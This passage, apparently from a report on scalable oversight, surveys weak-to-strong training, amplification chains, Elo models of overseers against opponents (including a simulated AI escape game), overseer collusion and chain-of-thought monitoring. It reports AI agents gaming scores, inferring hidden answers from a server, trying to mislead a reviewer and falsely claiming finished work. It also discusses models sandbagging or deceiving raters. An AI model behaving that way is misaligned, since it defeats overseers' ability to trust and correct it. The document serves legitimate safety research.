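The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pre-training the smallest. They did three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The reward-modelling task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

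| Task | PGR from simple training on the teacher's labels | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | over 20% across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | rose |
| Chess | near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | fell |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | stayed low |

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination, which is surprising because their training rewarded them only for agreeing with the teacher. But they did worst at reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The results also show no general rule for what happens as the capability gap grows, since larger students recovered more of the gap in language but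 less in chess.

The researchers got the biggest improvement on the language tasks by rewarding the student not only for agreeing with the teacher but also for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly worsened the results of smaller students.

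For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. None of the methods worked consistently on every task.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 200 wrong. If the 200 errors have nothing in common, the concept "the reviewer liked the film" matches 800 of the labels, and no other simple concept matches more. Copying the teacher would require memorising 200 unrelated exceptions, so a student that learned this concept in pre-training will probably use it instead and label nearly every new review correctly.

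Now suppose all 200 errors are sarcastic reviews that the teacher took literally. The concept "the review contains words of praise" then fits all 1,000 labels, so the student will probably learn that concept and repeat the teacher's mistake. How much a student gains therefore depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes as well as the number.

Some of the evidence from 2023 fits this explanation. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy on a sample of the language tasks. Training the large model on the teacher's faulty labels beforehand made the right concept easier to find inside it, raising the probe's accuracy to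 78%, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct answers.

If pre-training supplies the concepts, a student with too little of it should fail to outperform its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, from different points in their pre-training. They trained each version on a smaller model's judgements of which answers were helpful or harmless. The earliest versions essentially failed to beat their teachers. Later ones did better, until the improvement levelled off. In one set of tests, a linear probe's accuracy at reading the concept from the pre-trained model accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's eventual success.

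Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how a teacher's labels could bring out a concept in a small artificial network. They represent each example as a point in a space with d dimensions. Pre-training has already narrowed the concept to a smaller space with s dimensions, and the teacher's labels help the student find the exact direction within it. The number of examples the student needs grows as s^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of d. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, while a learner without the pre-training would need on the order of 10,000. The theorem guarantees only that the student's error falls to roughly the teacher's level, so it explains less about how a student surpasses its teacher than about how it picks up the concept.

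Pre-training isn't the only possible explanation for a student outperforming its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression, where the student has no pre-training and no more capacity than the teacher. The student can still do better if it sees a limited number of the teacher's labels, because it then can't reproduce the teacher exactly, and what it leaves out may be mostly error. With too few labels it also misses the pattern, and with too many it can inherit the teacher's errors. Language models probably benefit from both effects, but only pre-training could explain a student that knows far more than its teacher.

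### A limit set by the teacher

The 2023 students could also imitate their teachers too closely. When the capability gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked improved the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the peak.

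Yao and colleagues derived a limit of this kind. In their model, the student's expected squared distance from the right answer after t steps of training is at most about

cᵗD₀ + (1 − cᵗ)D∞

where c is slightly less than 1, D₀ is a bound on the distance at the start and D∞ is the level the bound approaches. D∞ has two parts. One is proportional to the size of each training step, so developers can shrink it by taking smaller steps. The other is 2(φ/μ)², where φ measures the teacher's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the right answer. Doubling the bias quadruples this part, and more labels from the same teacher don't reduce it.

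This is an upper bound, and a real student might do better. Yao and colleagues also model all of pre-training as a much simpler statistical procedure. But their real students levelled off too, and in simulations, very long training moved students' error back towards the teacher's. If the limit holds more widely, a more capable student might not get past it, because the bias comes from the teacher.

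How much a teacher's errors harm a student depends on the kind of error as well as the amount. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A more capable student can presumably represent more kinds of error, so greater ability might weaken this protection.

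### Good scores that don't transfer

People could label a superintelligence's work most reliably in situations they understand, but they would need its help most in situations they don't. Le, Cao and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026). They used three collections of answers rated for helpfulness and three rated for harmlessness. Collections in the same category are meant to capture the same quality, but their questions, writing styles and rating rules differ. They trained the teacher and student on one collection and tested them on the others.

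Some students that looked successful on familiar data gained little on other data. One beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another dataset. When a different method had the strong model write principles to guide the weak teacher, one student beat the teacher by 9.95 points on an unfamiliar dataset but fell 15.67 points behind on the one it had trained on.

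Le and colleagues think that training on the teacher's labels can make a student rely less on broadly useful concepts and more on quirks of one dataset. Their method penalises the student when its internal activity differs too much from what it was after pre-training. This method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

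They also reported PGRs as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. Values like these can arise when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. If the two are 0.1 points apart, a student that beats its teacher by 1.5 points has a PGR of 1,500%. PGR is informative only when the gap between teacher and ceiling is substantial.

### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

If the teacher's systematic errors limit the student, developers could try to remove those errors before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this in June with a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activity and estimates whether each label is right. They trained this network on a dataset with known answers, used it to score the teacher's labels on other data, and trained the student only on the labels it trusted most. Each column of the table shows the percentage of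 correct answers for one pair of teacher and student:

| | General knowledge, Qwen models | Chess, Qwen models | Chess, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 6.9 | 28.5 |
| Student before this training | 79.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen labels | 86.0 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Student trained on the most trusted labels | 87.1 | 44.1 | 41.5 |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0 | 39.9 | 54.5 |

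In the Qwen columns, the filtered labels worked at least as well as correct answers. This can happen in chess because the filter also changes which puzzles the student practises on. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the score was 43.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. The score of a student trained on an ordinary sample of correct answers is evidently not always an upper limit. With the OLMo models, the filter helped but left most of the gap in chess.

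Another weakness of PGR is that a high value can mainly reflect what the student could already do. On general knowledge, the student scored 79.4% before learning anything from its teacher, which already amounts to a PGR of 0.78. Randomly chosen labels raised the PGR to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's starting score, which gives 87% for random labels and 101% for trusted ones. The same caution applies to the 2023 language results, since the largest models could do many of those tasks nearly as well after seeing five examples in a prompt.

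The filter needs a related dataset with known answers, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Human teachers would pose a further problem, because nobody can read a person's internal activity in this way. Developers would have to estimate which human judgements to trust from outward signs, such as the person's confidence or whether other people agreed. In these experiments, filters based on the teacher's confidence usually did worse.

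### Nine AI agents and two researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a study of whether AI agents could find better weak-to-strong methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it in detail. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

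Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own computing environment and could share findings with the others on a forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, because agents without one quickly settled on similar ideas. Together they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week, and could send their answers to a scoring server as often as they liked. Still, their best method did well on tasks it had not been designed for, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in programming. Another of their leading methods reached 0.75 in maths but made results worse in programming.

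When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested this way.

The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then corrects its labels using the student's own judgment. Sonnet 4's underlying model showed preferences too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, because it accepted only a one-word choice between two responses. The failure fits the explanation that weak labels work by bringing out what the student already knows, since the method could correct little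 if that knowledge was missing or hard to elicit.

The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In maths, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer because it was usually right. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that another agent worked out hidden answers from how the server responded to its submissions. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely strict.

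People could recognise these tricks because they still understood what the agents were doing. Anthropic warns that later systems may produce ideas that are much harder to verify. Delegating the search for oversight methods would then create another system to oversee. The scoring server in this study also depended on correct answers that people already had.

### People as the teacher

A superintelligence trained on human writing might imitate human errors much more easily than a large model imitates a small model's errors, because such training makes a model good at predicting what people think and say. In the film-review example, a student that can predict people well could learn a different concept, "a human rater would call this favourable", which matches every label, including the mistaken ones, however scattered the mistakes seem. Burns and colleagues recognised this problem and warned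 that it might have made their results look too good. Rewarding the student's confidence might not solve it, because the student could be equally confident about what a rater would say.

The student models in these experiments also had an advantage that a superintelligence might lack. Pre-training text contains many correct human answers to questions like those in the tests, so the students may have needed only to recall them. Nobody has written down the answers to questions that no person can solve. A superintelligence might know such answers in a form that is harder to draw out with human labels. One experiment partly eases this concern. It used AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, to teach a vision model that had seen no category labels in pre-training, and the student still did significantly better than AlexNet.

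A more capable student might not cooperate. Weak-to-strong training assumes that a student will use what it knows when training makes that knowledge relevant. A system pursuing its own goals could give the answers its raters expected during training and act differently later. Performance gap recovered (PGR) might not reveal this even if people had the correct answers. If the system also held back when trained on those answers, the measured ceiling would be too low, and a PGR of 1 would mean only that it had held back equally in both cases. These experiments compare teaching methods and were not designed to detect whether a student was hiding something.

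The most basic difficulty with PGR is that it requires ground truth. Every score in the formula comes from comparing a model's answers with the correct ones, and the ceiling model must be trained on correct answers too. If people had those answers for the tasks they wanted a superintelligence to do, they would not need a weak teacher.

Unlabelled examples can't fill this gap in general. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teacher's labels and the trained student's answers are the same, but the correct answers differ. Training on the teacher's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Someone who saw only the labels and the student's answers could only guess whether the training had helped.

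In Li and Cai's setting, which covers only linear learners, a few correct answers can resolve what the teachers' labels leave undecided. The number needed depends on how much is undecided, not on the size of the student. For a superintelligence, people might get such answers by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true or by checking a proof in Lean. They would then have to assume that the student was equally reliable on questions they couldn't check, but the gains Le's students made often didn't carry over to another dataset of the same kind.

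Burns and colleagues proposed testing the analogy more directly by having children aged about eight supervise the strongest available models. The children would make human errors, and adults could mark the answers to provide ground truth. The experiment would still leave open whether the findings held for tasks that no adult could mark.

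## Chains of overseers, each a little stronger than the last

An eight-year-old might struggle to supervise an adult expert but manage to supervise a ten-year-old. If the ten-year-old could supervise a teenager, and the teenager the expert, each supervisor would face only a small capability gap. Several plans for overseeing a superintelligence use a similar chain of AI systems. People check a system slightly more capable than themselves, and once they trust it, they have it check the next, more capable one.

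### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person gets help from copies of the system she is training. Suppose she has to find the biggest risks in a hundred-page building design:

1. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the foundations suit the soil, and gives each to a copy of the current system.
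2. She combines the copies' answers into an answer to the whole question.
3. Developers train the system to give that answer directly, without the splitting.
4. Copies of the improved system help her in the next round.

At first the system answers at random, so it can only learn the simple answers the person gives without help. Once it has learned those, it can help her answer slightly harder questions. At each stage, the person and copies of the system together should be "modestly smarter" than one copy alone. If every question splits into ten, an answer after six rounds could draw on the equivalent of a million small human judgements.

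The amplified person can also act as an overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which she and the copies inspect the system whenever training changes it.

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in 2018. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a process in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems. For example, someone judging bridge designs could use two systems she had already trained, one to check calculations and the other to estimate costs.

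Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The system learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could split a real problem. Some problems may not divide well. An engineer can check a bridge's foundations and its deck separately, but it is harder to judge a research strategy by judging each experiment alone.

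*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "nested scalable oversight" for a chain in which each trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Each overseer in the chain is slightly less capable than the system it checks, whereas an amplified person is meant to be slightly more capable than the system they check. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence on chains comes from theory and small experiments.

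### Oversight as a game with two ratings

Engels and colleagues treat each link of the chain as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent trying to get past it. They had 14 language models play both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. A single rating would hide the difference when a model is good at catching deception but bad at deceiving. The usual Elo formula then converts the difference between an overseer's rating and its opponent's into the overseer's chance of winning.

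They expected a model's skill in each role to follow a simple curve as its general ability increased:

- below some level of general ability g₁, it can't play properly, and its rating stays at a minimum
- between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating rises by α points for each extra point of general ability
- above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stops rising

They tested this curve with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then leave the total between 17 and 20, within reach of 21. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly, better models wrote better ones, and the best found this strategy and could not improve further.

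The four main games were a social deduction game, a debate before a judge, a contest between hiding and finding flaws in computer code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company. Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how often a chain would succeed if the final system was 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises | Estimated success |
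|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | about constant | 51.7% |
| Social deduction | rises | rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Flaws in code | almost flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | rises | about constant | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, random play would almost never succeed. The simulated escape had the lowest success rate because the first overseer started too far behind. Only the overseer improved with ability in that game, but not enough to make up the difference.

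In the code game, the more capable opponents won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work as planned. The overseers were equally likely to notice a working flaw whether a weaker or a stronger model had written it. This is mildly reassuring, though the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

These percentages are estimates for the best number of steps, and Engels and colleagues never ran a chain. The weakest and strongest models they tested were 274 points apart, so the estimates for a gap of 400 also depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data.

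### How many steps a chain should have

Let G be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. Let D be the difference in skill at the game, meaning the final system's rating as an opponent minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If ratings in both roles rise by one point for each point of general ability, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

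P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]ⁿ

D − G compares the overseer with an opponent of the same general ability, and G/n is the part of the gap each step has to cross. The whole expression is raised to the power n because every step has to succeed.

Suppose G is 400 and D is 0. The final system is then much more capable in general than the first overseer, but only as good at getting past it as the overseer is at stopping it. An opponent with the same general ability as its overseer would be 400 points behind in the game.

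| Steps | Overseer's rating advantage at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

A second step helps because halving the gap raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 76%, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. A third step raises the chance at each step only to 82%, which isn't enough to make up for the extra risk. However small the steps become, that chance can't exceed an overseer's chance against an opponent of equal ability, which here is about 91%, so a chain with enough steps will almost certainly fail somewhere.

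The chain helps in this example only because the game favours the overseer. If D is also 400, an overseer and an opponent of equal ability each win half the time, and splitting the gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9.1% to 5.8%. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general ability.

For a superintelligence the gap could be much wider. If G is 2,000 and an opponent of equal ability is still 400 points behind in the game, a single step succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. The best chain, which has ten steps, does much better but still succeeds only 6.4% of the time. To improve much on that, developers would need forms of oversight that favour the overseer more strongly and continue to do so as both sides become more capable. In the code game the overseers' advantage didn't last, because the opponents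 improved faster than the overseers.

### Keeping control for years

Developers would probably need to repeat this process as they built new systems. If each attempt has a probability p of failing, a failure is permanent, and attempts happen at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With a 10% risk of failure each year, this half-life is about 6.6 years, and the chance of keeping control for 20 years is only 12%. Reducing the risk to 1% a year raises the half-life to 69 years. Developers could also lengthen the half-life by attempting the process less often, since a 10% risk each month would reduce it to 6.6 months.

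A constant yearly risk of losing control, however small, would fail Russell's standard of keeping control forever. If the risk instead began at 10% and halved every year, the chance of never losing control would be about 81%. The chain would therefore have to become more reliable over time, even as it oversaw more capable systems.

### Testing the assumptions

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real ones might not be. Dependence could make a chain more or less reliable. If the same strength in a method makes both steps succeed, the two-step chain could work up to 76% of the time, not 57.7%. A later overseer might also catch an earlier mistake, whereas the formula assumes that every failure is final. But a small mistake that did no harm at the first step might give the next overseer a distorted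 idea of what to check, making the second step much less likely to succeed.

The opponents were also ordinary language models playing a role. Researchers instructed them to deceive their overseers, and one model usually refused to take part in the simulated escape. A system that had learned during training to pursue its own goals might try harder and prepare for longer. It might also be easier to catch than these models if deception takes practice. In the escape game, another AI system narrated events and decided whether the attempt succeeded, so a plan only had to convince the narrator.

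Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. These ratings partly reflect what people like, so a model could gain points by improving its tone without getting better at finding a hidden flaw. The strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, so the slopes may be different for current systems.

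### Overseers with the same blind spots

Developers could make each step safer by using several overseers. If each of three overseers misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if they always miss the same flaws, the failure rate is 10%, the same as with one overseer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two good models will often agree just because both are usually right, so the researchers had to allow for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, making 82% altogether. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they share half of the extra agreement that was possible:

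(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Their own measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones.

They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a Llama model right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. An overseer in a chain might also overrate a successor that resembled it.

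The most worrying result for chains is that, in a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers grouped the models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Choosing overseers from different companies may therefore provide less protection as systems improve. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Developers still have good reason to measure how much their overseers' mistakes overlap before counting the overseers as separate checks.

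Collusion would be worse than shared blind spots, because the overseers would notice a problem and deliberately hide it. Engels and colleagues mention that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive a judge, but didn't test this. Overseers might have a reason to collude if they shared a goal that people would try to remove. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can coordinate when developers believe they are isolated, though those agents weren't overseeing one another. Developers could plant known violations to see whether an overseer reports them, but a sufficiently capable overseer might recognise the planted ones and report only those.

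### When AI helps to build its own overseers

In a chain, people would increasingly rely on one generation of AI to judge whether the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could go badly wrong even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. In the plan they examine, developers first establish that one AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Copies of that system then do much of the research needed to judge its successor, which does the same for the next one.

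The research could contain mistakes that people are especially likely to miss, partly because training on human approval favours errors that reviewers overlook. The system may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some errors are already common on very difficult tasks. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

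Correct research can also lead to the wrong conclusion if people combine the results badly. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the new system is safe as if it is scheming. Someone who started with even odds and treated the papers as independent would double the odds of safety ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But if all ten papers depended on the same doubtful assumption, together they might provide little more evidence than one. The odds of safety would then be about 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming would be about 33%.

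Amplification and recursive reward modelling might not solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a safety assessment is split into parts, someone must still decide how much each experiment matters. Current methods also offer no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. In most sciences, later work can expose a mistaken assessment, but here developers might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

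AI systems could also weaken the safeguards around their successors. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies two ways this could happen inside a company. A misaligned model could deliberately undermine the company's safety systems, or staff could rely so heavily on a model that their own checks deteriorate. A later model could then exploit the weakness. The reviewers did not claim to have observed either. The second is easy to overlook when each new system passes its tests, because it requires no bad intentions from any AI system.

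The circularity may not be fatal. Human researchers also train their successors and share assumptions with them. People can keep some checks independent of the chain, such as tests with known answers or proofs that a simple program can verify. But such checks are easiest to find for well-understood problems.

### Anthropic's test of delegated safety work

An August 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley shows how well delegation can work when such tests exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, seeking power and complying with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Each method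 got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents saw the scores on three to five tests, but not the questions, and the researchers kept one further test hidden from them.

The best methods improved the models' behaviour on all ten hidden tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the paper on Anthropic's website, also gives figures for the tests the agents could optimise for. On those, the best method closed between 26% of the gap to a perfect score (for sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a scoring system). The other version's narrower title, which includes "well-characterized" and omits "reliably", fits these results better.

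Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference to their results.

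In an experiment that resembled a single link in a chain, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

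This is promising, but the gap was very small, and Sonnet 5 was improving the same audit score the researchers used to judge the result. People had also chosen the ten problems and built the measures for them. The study doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 could have found a problem nobody had described, or whether its improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods that the paper reported as its best came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the system that reviewed the agents' code and confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may have shared their blind spots.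 Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also expect alignment research to slow down relative to other AI research. Their agents could try well over a hundred methods because each took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works on its own for days. If testing each safety method took that long while capabilities were still quick to measure, the next system in the chain could be ready before anyone had finished checking the previous one.

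## Following the reasoning of a more capable system

An overseer who could follow how a system reached a decision would depend less on judging the result. She might spot a false assumption before it caused harm, or notice that the system was hiding something. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, separates two obstacles to following a system's reasoning: opacity, where people lack the tools to read it, and incomprehensibility, where they could read it but not understand it.

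### Why better tools are only half an answer

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The program is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the details as a trade secret. Rost calls this opacity without incomprehensibility, because people could have understood the program if its details had been published. A page of advanced mathematics has the opposite problem for most people, who can see every symbol but can't follow the reasoning.

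Better tools could make a superintelligence's reasoning visible, but overseers would still have to understand it, and Rost expects that they usually couldn't. If a system's advantage comes from mental operations that people can't perform, restricting it to reasoning they can follow would remove the advantage. Only some advantages are of this kind. A system might be far better than people at finding ideas that they can understand once they see them, just as a chess player can recognize a checkmate they couldn't have found. Rost's main concern is political, but his argument also depends on the factual question of how much of a superhuman system's knowledge people can learn.

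### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They found the ideas in three steps:

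1. For each position, AlphaZero's network produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights, v, on these numbers. They compared a line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a v that used few activations and satisfied v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.
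2. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others.
3. They tested whether the concept was new, by checking that patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce v more accurately than patterns in human games.

The second step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the third eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%.

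Each grandmaster first tried puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
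| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had originally wanted. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough that White could sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

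Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance an extremely unlikely explanation. But that error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the reported error implies.

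The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or just became more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They controlled for something similar with their AI student by also teaching it from random positions, and could have done the same with people.

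The study is good evidence that the best human experts can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge. It can't show how much, because the researchers chose concepts that were teachable. A grandmaster could also find AlphaZero's move without understanding why it works. Schut and colleagues admit that they couldn't say exactly what the examples of the bishop concept had in common. An overseer would need to learn more than the grandmasters did, because she would have to recognise when the system's idea was a mistake.

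Go provides evidence from many more players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and others, which found that human play improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players abandoned traditional strategies. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people adopt a machine's strategy only if they can recognise that it is better, learn it and pass it on. The first condition is easy to meet in Go because games have winners. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been extremely useful to biologists, but according to the same paper its discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions.

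### Reading a model's written reasoning

Language models offer a more direct view of their reasoning than AlphaZero does, because many of them write it down. A chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another system reads this text for signs of misbehaviour and can block an action or pass it to a person. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from several competing companies, recommended such monitoring as an imperfect but valuable addition to other safety methods.

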